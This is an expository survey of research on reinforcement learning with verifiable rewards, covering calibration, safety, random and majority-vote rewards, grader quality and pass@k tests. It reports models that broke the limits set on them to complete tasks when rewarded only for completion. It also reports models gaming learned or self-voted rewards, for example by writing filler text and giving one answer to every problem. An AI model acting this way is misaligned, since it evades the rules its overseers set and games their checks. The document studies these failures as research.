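Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and measured its confidence in two ways. One uses the probabilities the model gives to its own tokens, and the other asks the model to state a number. These are averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

| Measure | Token probabilities, before | After | Stated confidence, before | After |
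|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 49.0% | 60.4% | 46.4% | 57.4% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.311 | 0.248 | 0.435 | 0.372 |
| Overconfidence error | 0.312 | 0.362 | 0.426 | 0.363 |
| Separation of right from wrong answers | 0.796 | 0.749 | 0.609 | 0.532 |

Whether RLVR harms calibration depends on the measure. Ma and colleagues emphasize that overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 during training, but this measure counts only the groups where confidence exceeds accuracy. Overall calibration error fell, because accuracy rose and closed part of the gap with confidence. When confidence is measured by what the model states, overconfidence error fell too.

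The last row gives the probability that a correct answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. It changes in the same direction under both methods. After training, the model's stated confidence was closer to its accuracy on average, but it was almost useless for deciding which answers to trust.

A different reward can address this. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state a confidence $q$ and subtracts a Brier score, the squared distance between that number and the verifier's mark $v$:

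$$r=v-(q-v)^2.$$

Suppose the model has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 30% confidence, its average reward is $0.3-0.21=0.09$. If it states 90%, the average is $0.3-0.57=-0.27$. The average reward is highest when the stated confidence matches the model's chance of being right, and a higher chance of being right still increases the reward. The paper proves that maximizing such a reward yields both accuracy and calibration.

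In Ma and colleagues' experiments, this reward improved calibration but lowered accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.0% to 32.8%. The proof describes the optimum, which a real training run may not reach. Ma and colleagues show that when a model is overconfident, the update that most improves accuracy tends to worsen calibration. They therefore reward the reasoning for correctness and the stated confidence for honesty, and apply each reward only to its own part of the text. This kept average accuracy at 60.8% and lowered the calibration error to 0.128.

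### Harmful requests and forbidden shortcuts

The evidence on safety is mixed, and results seem to depend on whether unsafe behavior helps the model earn the reward. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that RLVR improved mathematics and coding while leaving measures of harmfulness essentially unchanged, whereas SFT increased harmfulness. The result held, with only slight drift, for models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. According to the paper's theory, training with a drift penalty preserves safety as long as the reward is largely unrelated to unsafe answers, as it is when a model solves equations. However, many developers now train without the penalty, and preserving existing refusals does not teach a model which requests to refuse.

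*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) studied tasks in which breaking the rules helps. The model received a task and limits on what it was allowed to do. Before training, it completed the task within those limits in 72.9% of attempts. After training that rewarded only completion, the figure fell to 25.0%. When the researchers instead trained the original model with an added penalty for violations, the figure rose from 72.9% to 91.7%, and the model also got more useful work done than before training.

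The harm in this experiment thus came from an incomplete reward, and a more complete verified reward fixed the problem. This was possible because a program could detect the violations. But whether a request for medical or chemical information is harmful often depends on context that a program can't check.

### Ranking by correctness first

Many researchers regard the two methods as complements. The simplest way to combine them is to use a different reward for each type of task, as in R1's training and Yin and colleagues' mixed run. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) combines both kinds of reward on the same answer, using a verifier and a process reward model, which is a learned model that rates the steps of a solution as well as its result.

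Adding the two scores together is risky. Suppose the verifier counts for 20% and the process score for 80%. A correct answer with a process score of 0.3 gets $0.2+0.24=0.44$, and a wrong one with a process score of 0.9 gets 0.72, so training favors the wrong answer. G3PO avoids this by sorting the answers. All correct answers rank above all wrong ones, and the process score decides the order within each group. With $G$ answers, the one at rank $\rho$ gets the advantage

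$$A=2-(\rho-1)\,\frac{4}{G-1},$$

and tied answers share their average rank. For six answers, two of them correct, the result looks like this:

| Verifier | Process score | Advantage under GRPO, verifier only | Advantage under G3PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.7 | +1.41 | +2.0 |
| Correct | 0.4 | +1.41 | +1.2 |
| Wrong | 0.9 | −0.71 | +0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.6 | −0.71 | −0.4 |
| Wrong | 0.5 | −0.71 | −1.2 |
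| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.71 | −2.0 |

The third row shows a side effect of the formula. When fewer than half of the answers are correct, G3PO gives a positive advantage to the best-rated wrong ones, so training makes them more likely. This can help on hard problems, where a nearly correct solution is worth imitating. If every answer is wrong, G3PO still provides a training signal, unlike GRPO, but that signal comes entirely from the process reward model.

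Pronesti and colleagues tested G3PO on models with 7 billion parameters. Across seven mathematics benchmarks, average accuracy rose from 28.0% to 37.4% with the verifier alone, 37.1% with the process score alone and 42.1% with G3PO. On four sets of medical questions, G3PO reached 65.2%, compared with 62.7% for the verifier alone and 60.0% before training. The mathematics results come from a single run of each method, so the random variation between runs is unknown.

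They attribute the gain to the strict priority of correctness, but their own comparison casts doubt on this. The best weighted sum also ranks every correct answer above every wrong one, because it puts 80% of the weight on the verifier and the process score lies between 0 and 1. It averaged only 39.5%, so the remaining 2.6 points must come from something else, perhaps the use of ranks instead of raw scores.

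G3PO did not prevent the model from exploiting the learned score, but it reduced the resulting loss of accuracy. When Pronesti and colleagues trained three times as long with G3PO, the average process score rose from 0.64 to 0.77 and answers nearly doubled in length, while accuracy fell from 78.1% to 77.6%. With an unweighted sum of the two rewards, the process score rose to 0.91 and accuracy fell from 76.4% to 74.8%.

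G3PO's strict ranking makes verifier errors more harmful. If a matcher rejects a correct answer because of its formatting, G3PO places that answer below every accepted one, however good its reasoning. A weighted sum would let the process score offset part of the error. The method also needs a verifier, so requests about taste or advice, which have none, still depend on the quality of the learned score.

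## Experiments that corrupt or remove the verifier

Researchers test how much of the gain from verified rewards depends on correct grading by training the same model on the same problems with less accurate rewards. Some assign rewards at random or reward wrong answers. Others have the model grade its own answers, or use a weaker grader that often disagrees with stronger ones.

### Random and wrong rewards

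*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba math model, with GRPO on a public collection of math problems, changing only the reward between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, before training, and each run lasted 300 steps.

| Reward | What earns a 1 | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | The correct answer | 29.1 |
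| Majority vote | The starting model's most frequent answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Wrong label | A wrong answer that the starting model often gives | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers. Randomly rewarding 0.1%, 30% or 70% of answers led to similar improvements at different speeds. Rewarding no answers had no effect, because every answer then has an advantage of zero.

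Outside the Qwen family, the two OLMo 2 models, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with correct reference answers. Random and wrong rewards left Llama models about where they started or made them worse. Even for Qwen, the effect depended on the test. On the 2024 AIME, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points from random rewards and 15.3 from correct ones. On the 2025 AIME, which is newer than all the models' training data, correct rewards worked clearly better, and the others changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

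Shao and colleagues traced part of the effect to the Python code that Qwen2.5-Math often writes in its reasoning but cannot run. Before training, 65% of its answers contained such code, and 60.9% of those were correct, compared with 28.0% of the rest. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90%. Prompting the model to write code also raised accuracy.

More frequent use of code explains only about 8 of the 21 points gained. If answers with and without code had each kept their original accuracy, raising the share with code from 65% to 90% would have lifted overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%. The rest of the gain must have come from other improvements in the answers.

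A coin toss moves the model in a consistent direction, which is also puzzling because random pushes should cancel out. In a 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to GRPO's clipping, which cuts off the training signal once a token's probability rises or falls by more than a set share, for example 20%. A token with a probability of 2% then gets no further push above 2.4% or below 1.6%. For a token at 90%, the lower limit is 72%, but the upper limit would be 108%, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore limits only the downward pushes on tokens the model already strongly favors, so the model drifts toward what it already tended to write.

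### The dispute over contamination and baselines

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) proposes the simpler explanation that Qwen had seen the test questions during pre-training. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest of a MATH-500 problem from its first 60% in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that no model could have memorized, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

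The paper also found that the baseline was too low because Qwen's official chat template, the fixed text placed around a question, substantially lowered the base model's accuracy. Part of any later gain may therefore come from the model getting used to the template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which had already gone through ordinary post-training, improved little in the same experiments.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers on reinforcement learning, starting with *Spurious Rewards*. They argue that if training has improved a model's reasoning, the trained model should at least beat the original model given a few worked examples in its prompt, since adding examples requires no training.

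*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) defends the role of random rewards and considers its training problems uncontaminated because they do not appear among the published sources for Qwen2.5-Math. This answers only part of the objection, because memorized test questions would inflate the results even if the training problems were new. Gupta and Joshi also list model strength as a competing explanation, on the grounds that the clipping bias is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. They consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping rules and models.

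*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) uses random rewards to find out what a model can already do. One experiment trained an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens, either alone or after an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. The rewards were coin tosses in both cases, but accuracy after 500 steps differed sharply. The paper attributes the difference to the instruction prompting useful behavior, which some of the random updates then reinforce. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

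These explanations are compatible, because clipping would explain how a random reward can change a model at all, while memorization, coding habits and an unfamiliar template would explain why that change raises the score. The difference between the 2024 and 2025 AIME results makes memorization hard to dismiss, although each exam has only 30 problems.

The dispute affects other research because Qwen models are the usual starting point for experiments with verified rewards, including Absolute Zero and the comparison of RLVR with RLHF by Yin and colleagues. A run with random rewards is a useful control for such experiments. In Shao and colleagues' results, training with correct rewards gave a score 29.1 points higher than no training, but only 7.7 points higher than training with random rewards.

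### Voting in place of an answer key

A majority vote doesn't use an answer key either, but it carries information because a model's most frequent answer is usually right more often than a single answer. The accuracy of the most frequent of $k$ answers is called maj@k.

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained models directly on test questions without reference answers, using the majority vote among the model's own answers as the label. Each vote counts 64 answers, and GRPO trains on 32 of them. The answers come from the current model, so the labels can improve as it does.

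| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC, an easier contest | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9% → 24.0% | 32.6% → 59.3% | 55.8% → 83.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8% → 0% | 15.4% → 24.8% | 40.8% → 51.0% |

The accuracy of the majority vote over 64 samples (maj@64) also improved, rising from 66.4% to 85.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. After training, even the model's average accuracy on individual answers was above 66.4%, although the vote was the only source of labels. Correct labels on some questions must have helped the model answer others.

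The same doubts apply to some of this gain. Shao and colleagues' model reached 70.8% with coin-toss rewards, not far above the untrained model's 66.4% with voting. On science questions, where a habit like writing code is less useful, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL on ten models and found that it often failed outside the Qwen family. Zuo and colleagues did get gains with Llama and Mistral models, but smaller ones. They trained on the test questions, so their figures are not comparable with ordinary test scores, though training on one benchmark also raised accuracy on the others.

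The vote is least reliable when the model's answers are divided. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sampled 64 answers to each MATH-500 problem from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and grouped the answers by frequency. Frequent answers were generally right, rare ones were mostly wrong, and those in between could be either. The paper suggests using as few of the in-between answers as possible.

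A wrong answer that wins the vote also becomes harder to dislodge. Suppose a model gives a wrong answer 40% of the time and the right one 35% of the time. With the drift penalty at $\beta=0.5$, the optimum multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 7.39, so the wrong answer rises to 83% and the right one falls to 10%. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a popular error gains votes each round, and breaks this cycle by checking answers with a tool, which reintroduces a verifier.

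### From rivaling the answer key to collapse

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained for longer and compared rewards from the vote with rewards from an answer key on the same problems. They started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tested the trained models on three contests that were not in the training data. On MATH or older AIME problems, training with the vote matched the best accuracy reached with the answer key, roughly double the base model's.

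The next experiment trained the model on DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems. Without the answer key, accuracy at first rose as fast as with it. It peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the final accuracy of the run with the answer key, and then fell steeply, while that run continued to improve. When accuracy fell, the model's reward rose sharply. The model had begun to write essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost every problem.

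Giving the same answer to every problem maximizes the majority-vote reward. If all 32 answers to a problem agree, they all match the majority and earn the full reward, whether or not they are right, so the model does not need to do any mathematics. Training on MATH for more than two passes through the data led to a similar collapse.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid or delay it:

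- **Stopping early.** Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test set, so checking progress on a few problems with known answers was enough to choose the stopping point. They used 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems.
- **Fixing the labels.** They took the votes from the base model once and kept them. A model that gives the same answer to everything then no longer earns the full reward. Training became much more stable, with similar accuracy.
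- **Choosing easier problems.** They kept the third of DAPO on which the base model did best, or on which its votes agreed most. The second choice needs no reference answers. Accuracy kept improving over three passes and came close to that of training on all of DAPO with correct answers.

No collapse occurred when they trained on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, as in TTRL. They suspect that with so few questions, the model soon settles on one answer to each, which makes all advantages zero and stops training. TTRL's stability may therefore depend on its small training sets.

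### A model that filters its own answers

A model can also judge its answers instead of counting them. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, gave Qwen3 models questions in mathematics, science and programming without reference answers. Each model wrote eight solutions to each question and checked each solution in three ways. It guessed the question from the solution and compared the guess with the real question, looked for errors of fact or logic, and judged whether the answer was correct. It repeated each check five times, and only solutions that passed all 15 checks entered the fine-tuning set.

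Requiring all fifteen verdicts to accept a solution makes this a strict filter. If each verdict independently accepted right solutions 95% of the time and wrong ones 60% of the time, 46% of the right solutions would pass, but only about one in 2,000 wrong ones would. Real verdicts are not independent because they come from the same model, so repeating the question won't correct an error the model makes consistently.

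| Qwen3-4B | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 59.3% | 69.3% |
| HMMT, a university-run contest | 39.3% | 46.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.8% | 60.4% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5% | 41.9% |

The average gain on the two mathematics contests was 8.4 points. The 16.7 points in the paper's abstract are the sum of the two gains. Asking five times whether the solution was correct, with the same prompt each time, gave an average gain of only 4.9 points, so the variety of checks mattered as well as their number.

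The programming results are the best evidence that the filter contributes. Fine-tuning on filtered solutions improved the model, while fine-tuning on unfiltered ones made it worse than before. Lee and Liang removed incomplete solutions from both sets, so the gain is hard to explain as practice in writing complete answers. They did not compare the filter with an answer key, so the results don't show how much a real verifier would have added. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, improved less and got slightly worse on one science test.

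### Why many wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* how a vote that is often wrong can train a model almost as an answer key would. They argue that the update from a whole batch of problems is what matters, and that the errors in a batch may cancel out.

The simplest case is random error. Suppose every mark flips with probability $e$, independently of the others. An answer whose correct mark is $r$ then receives, on average,

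$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde r]=(1-e)\,r+e\,(1-r)=(1-2e)\,r+e.$$

Subtracting the group's average removes the constant $e$, so each advantage is on average $1-2e$ times its correct value. The expected update is scaled by the same factor, which makes it smaller but keeps its direction.

When each mark is flipped with probability $e=0.3$, the average update shrinks to 40% of its original length. Suppose two of the eight answers in a group are correct. With perfect marks, the advantages are $+0.75$ for each correct answer and $-0.25$ for each wrong one (before any division by the standard deviation). With flipped marks, a correct answer earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3, so the group's average is 0.4 and the advantages become $+0.3$ and $-0.1$. The flips also add noise, so training needs more answers to make the same progress. At $e=0.5$ the average update is zero, and above that it points the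 wrong way.

The same calculation works for unequal error rates. If a verifier rejects a share $a$ of right answers and accepts a share $b$ of wrong ones at random, the update shrinks to $1-a-b$ of its original length. With the error rates that Gupta and Joshi list for competition mathematics, that would be about 90% for a rule-based matcher and about 50% for a language model used as the verifier.

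Training runs support this for random errors. Plesner and colleagues report that randomly flipping up to 20% of the marks in their earlier experiment with programming tests lowered the score by only about one point late in training.

Errors with a common cause behave differently from random ones. Wilson and colleagues flipped marks on the same answers from a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, either at random or by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest incorrect ones right. They estimated the cosine of the angle between the resulting expected update and the correct one, which is 1 if the two point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

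| Share of marks flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by length |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Values slightly above 1 result from estimation error. Every length-based flip pushes the model toward shorter answers, whatever the problem, so the errors add up instead of canceling.

A formula in the paper shows how this depends on the batch size $B$. Let $w$ be the share of problems with a wrong label, and let $R$ be the size of the sideways part of the update relative to the correct update. If the errors on single problems are about as large as the correct signals, then

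$$R^2=w\,\frac{1+(wB-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}.$$

Here $\rho_g$ measures how well the correct updates from different problems agree in direction, and $\rho_e$ measures the same agreement among the errors. Wilson and colleagues measured a $\rho_g$ of about 0.022 on problems where the vote was right. Suppose half the labels are wrong. If the errors share no direction, $R$ is 0.28 with 256 problems and falls to 0.10 with 2,048. If the errors agree as much as the correct updates do, $R$ is 0.54 with 256 problems and 0.51 with 2,048, and no batch size brings it below 0.5.

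The remaining question is which kind of error a majority vote makes. Wilson and colleagues measured this on five models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They stored a compressed gradient for every answer, so they could work out the update that each reward would have produced from the same answers. Even two correctly labeled batches never give quite the same update, because they contain different problems. To correct for this, they split the problems into halves and computed

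$$c=\frac{\cos(\text{vote},\text{key})}{\sqrt{\cos(\text{key},\text{key})\,\cos(\text{vote},\text{vote})}},$$

where each cosine compares updates from different halves. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this gives $0.360/\sqrt{0.371\times0.352}$, or about 1.00. On all five models the estimates lay between 0.99 and 1.02, and none differed measurably from 1. The vote's errors were about as unrelated to each other as random rewards are.

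Wrong labels did little harm even on the problems that had them. One batch contained 76 such problems, and the update based on votes still made correct answers more likely on an estimated 82% of them. At usual batch sizes, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem, and the other problems in the batch account for the rest.

This near-equivalence applies to single updates. Over a whole run, training with correct answers still worked better than training with votes. After 20 steps of training a 4-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on MATH-500 had risen by 23.7 points with votes and 26.2 with correct answers. The difference was larger in maj@64, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 samples, which rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with correct answers. Training with votes mostly made the model give its most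 common answer more often. A larger batch did not close the gap, and the errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

The training runs lasted only 26 steps and used one Qwen model. Wilson and colleagues note that Qwen models improve even with unrelated rewards. The Llama measurements cover only the start of training.

### Cheap graders for rubrics

Plesner and colleagues tested whether a cheap rubric grader is good enough for training. They screened 52 language models as graders of medical answers, chose 12, and used them to train Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. Three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, scored the results.

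All four authors work for Handshake AI, which supplies AI developers with expert-written training data. The company has a commercial interest in showing that training with rubrics is affordable.

The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on hard medical questions. Agreement is the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) measured against the three frontier models. The untrained model scored 0.16.

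| Grader used in training | Agreement | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.76 | 0.08 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.54 | 0.21 |

Across all three fields, Gemma 4 26B captured 95% of the improvement achieved with the best of the graders Plesner and colleagues tried, and its grading cost was 98.8% lower than that of the frontier models. They didn't train a model with a frontier grader because it would have cost too much, so the experiment doesn't show that Gemma is 95% as good as Claude for this purpose. They also picked Gemma after seeing the results. A still cheaper choice captured 82% of the gain overall, but only 46% on the full set of medical questions.

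Agreement predicted the outcome only loosely, partly because GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. If a grader wrongly credits all eight answers for using plain language, every score rises by the same amount and no advantage changes. The F1 score counts eight errors, but they don't affect training. An error that reverses the order of two answers counts only once but does more damage.

Qwen3 8B agreed with the frontier models as often as Gemma 4 26B did, but when it was the grader for training a copy of itself, the copy's score fell by half. Self-judgment can't be the whole explanation, because scores also fell when the same grader was used to train the 4-billion-parameter model (from 0.15 to 0.09) and the smallest model (from 0.08 to 0.06). Plesner and colleagues did not find the cause.

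Smaller models were generally more fragile. On the full set of medical questions, training improved the 1.7-billion-parameter model with only three of the 11 graders. With LFM2 as the grader, the model's answers shrank from about 800 tokens to one. In the legal and financial runs, answers instead grew almost to the 5,000-token limit, which cut off between 35% and 96% of them by the end. The study has no controlled repetitions of the same run, so small differences between graders may be due to chance.

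### Which errors a model learns from

The results with coin tosses and with randomly flipped marks are consistent. Rewarding by coin toss is equivalent to flipping marks at a rate of $e=0.5$. The expected update is then zero, so a model that improves isn't learning from the reward. Clipping moves the model toward behavior it already favors, which helps if that behavior is good. A high score after training with inaccurate marks can therefore come from the reward or from clipping, and only a control run can separate the two.

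The collapse that Shafayat and colleagues saw is also consistent with Wilson and colleagues' theory, although Wilson and colleagues' measurements stop long before that point. When a model gives the same answer to every problem, its errors are about as widely shared as they can be. Batch size may also have contributed, because Shafayat and colleagues used 16 problems per step, while Wilson and colleagues estimate that correct signals begin to dominate at a batch size between 37 and 66. Measuring the gradients of such a run shortly before it collapses would test the explanation directly.

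The two papers give different advice on whether to update the labels during training. Wilson and colleagues recommend fresh labels because they found that votes from the current model delivered 98% of the correct update at step 20, compared with 63% for votes from the original model. Shafayat and colleagues got more stable training from fixed labels. Both can be right, because fresh labels provide more of the correct update at each step but can also pick up errors that the model develops during training, while fixed labels stay the same.

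A similar difference may explain why Lee and Liang's models improved by judging themselves while Plesner and colleagues' 8-billion-parameter model got worse. Lee and Liang filtered one fixed set of solutions, using 15 verdicts for each, then fine-tuned on the solutions that remained. In Plesner and colleagues' rubric experiment, the grader marked new answers for about 100 steps, giving one quick verdict per criterion. This gave the model many chances to drift toward whatever the grader overrated.

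A verifier's error rate alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it is good enough. Real verifiers' errors are usually systematic, but some systematic errors are harmless. A matcher that rejects "seventy-seven" pushes the model to write 77, which doesn't make its answers less correct. A grader that favors confident answers, or a test suite that always misses the same kind of case, pushes the model toward worse answers, and the effect grows with longer training.

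## Tests of whether verified rewards add new ability

A model that scores higher after training may have learned to solve new problems, or it may just be more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally, which researchers call sharpening. Average accuracy can rise in either case, so most tests give the base model and the trained model many attempts at each problem and compare their pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts.

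Suppose training changes a model's success rates on two problems as follows:

| | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, success per attempt | 30% | 90% |
| Problem B, success per attempt | 1% | 0.01% |
| Pass@1 | 15.5% | 45% |
| Pass@256 | 96% | 51% |

The base model has a 92% chance of solving B at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 2.5% for the trained model. The base model is better for someone who can check 256 answers, although the trained model is better for someone who asks only once.

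### Curves that cross

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in many public models. They compared four models (Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and Llama with 8 billion) with versions trained by GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. They used six mathematics benchmarks and allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They also tested models trained for programming and for mathematics with images.

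The trained models scored higher when $k$, the number of attempts per problem, was small, but the base models overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at $k=128$.

Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 competition problems, and tested it on 821 others from the same collection:

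| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the new problems, the first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 15 points and lowered pass@256 by less than one point, while the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. The early loss in pass@256 depended on the algorithm. Of the six algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, three ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on the new problems.

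A loss of variety explains only part of the decline. Raising the trained model's sampling temperature until its output was as random as the base model's improved its pass@k a little, but its pass@k still stayed below the base model's. A drift penalty, which in theory preserves variety, considerably lowered pass@128 in testing.

### Whether the base model already had the solutions

Yue and colleagues go further and conclude from these results that the base model could already produce all the reasoning the trained model uses. On the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and the trained model solved 19, all of them among the 23. In the sample of programming problems they list, however, the trained model solved one that the base model had missed.

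They then measured how surprising the trained model's answers were to the base model, using perplexity:

$$\text{PPL}(y\mid x)=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

A perplexity of 1.25 means that the base model gave the answer's tokens a typical probability of 80% each. The trained model's answers had perplexities as low as those of the base model's most typical answers.

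The perplexity test is weak evidence that the base model would have found the same solutions as the trained model. It covered two problems, with 16 answers per problem from each model, and perplexity averages over all the tokens. If a 1,000-token solution depends on one idea, and the base model gives the token that introduces it a probability of one in a million, that token raises the perplexity by only about 1.4%, but the base model would almost never write the solution.

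A wrong argument can end in the right number, so Yue and colleagues checked by hand the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed easily guessed problems, the base model had valid solutions to five of six (excluding one unclear case) and the trained model to four of six.

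Distillation gave a different result. DeepSeek had fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on reasoning written by R1, and this model scored higher than its base model at every $k$. Yue and colleagues conclude that a stronger teacher can add reasoning that the base model lacks, while RLVR cannot. The comparison shows that a model of the same size can exceed the base model's limit. But the two methods also differ greatly in how much information they provide, because the teacher supplied complete solutions and a verifier only grades answers.

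### Counting only sound reasoning

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of getting any given problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore use CoT-Pass@K, which works like pass@k but counts an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning before it (the chain of thought, or CoT) are correct. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each chain of thought several times, and the researchers inspected some of the cases in which the two metrics disagreed.

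Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The base model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as in the earlier study. Under the new metric, however, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every $K$ up to 1,024. The gap was wider on the 2025 contest, which took place after the base model's training data ended. On two easier benchmarks, the base model also reached sound solutions given enough attempts. Training brought no improvement on Minerva, even under the new metric, which Wen and colleagues attributed to the training problems all having integer answers.

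They also explain how a reward for answers alone can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, sound attempts earn an above-average reward, so GRPO makes them more common even though nobody checks the reasoning. The effect stops once every attempt at a problem gets the right answer. In their training run, the judge typically accepted the reasoning behind only about 70% of the correct answers to problems that had reached this point.

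The judge is the weak point because, as Wen and colleagues acknowledge, the trained model may have learned to write reasoning in which the judge finds no error, even if it isn't correct. The judge also learned from a version of R1, so it may follow long, careful solutions more easily than the base model's terse ones. Their programming results avoid this problem, because guessing a program that passes all its tests is nearly impossible. AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of the model it started from on most versions of LiveCodeBench, at up to 1,024 attempts.

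### Longer training

In 2025, researchers on NVIDIA's ProRL project offered another explanation for the crossing curves: the earlier models had trained too briefly and on a single subject. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), they claimed that prolonged training can enable a model to solve some problems that the base model could not solve even with extensive sampling. Wen and colleagues report that the ProRL researchers also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

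NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes such training for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. The training used about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, over eight consecutive runs. When progress stalled, the researchers replaced the reference model in the drift penalty with a recent copy of the model in training, so the penalty no longer tied the model to its starting point. Average accuracy rose by 14.7 points in mathematics and 54.8 points on logic puzzles. Some of the puzzle gain came from better formatting, because the starting model had put its answers in a box when the instructions asked for tags. These scores measure single attempts, so they can't show whether the model solves problems that were previously out of reach.

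Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested the ProRL model and three others on 1,060 competition problems, with 128 attempts each and up to 32,000 tokens per answer. The figures show each trained model's lead over its starting model, in points:

| Trained model | Lead at $k=1$ | Lead at $k=128$ | Statistically supported crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 | −2.0 | Yes |
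| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 | −2.1 | Yes |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 | +0.8 | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 | −0.1 | No |

Prolonged training thus did not prevent a loss at high $k$, at least in mathematics. The test did not include the puzzles, where the ProRL recipe had its largest gains.

Yang uses a stricter standard for a crossing than earlier work did. Estimates of pass@k at neighboring values of $k$ reuse the same answers, so one unlucky set of samples can push a whole stretch of the curve below zero. Yang therefore requires a clear lead at some small $k$ and a clear deficit at a larger one, with a margin of error that holds for the whole curve. Of nine public models tested with shorter token limits, only one met this standard. It did so narrowly, and no longer met it after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used four of the nine models, but only half of Yang's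 problems came from a benchmark in their study.

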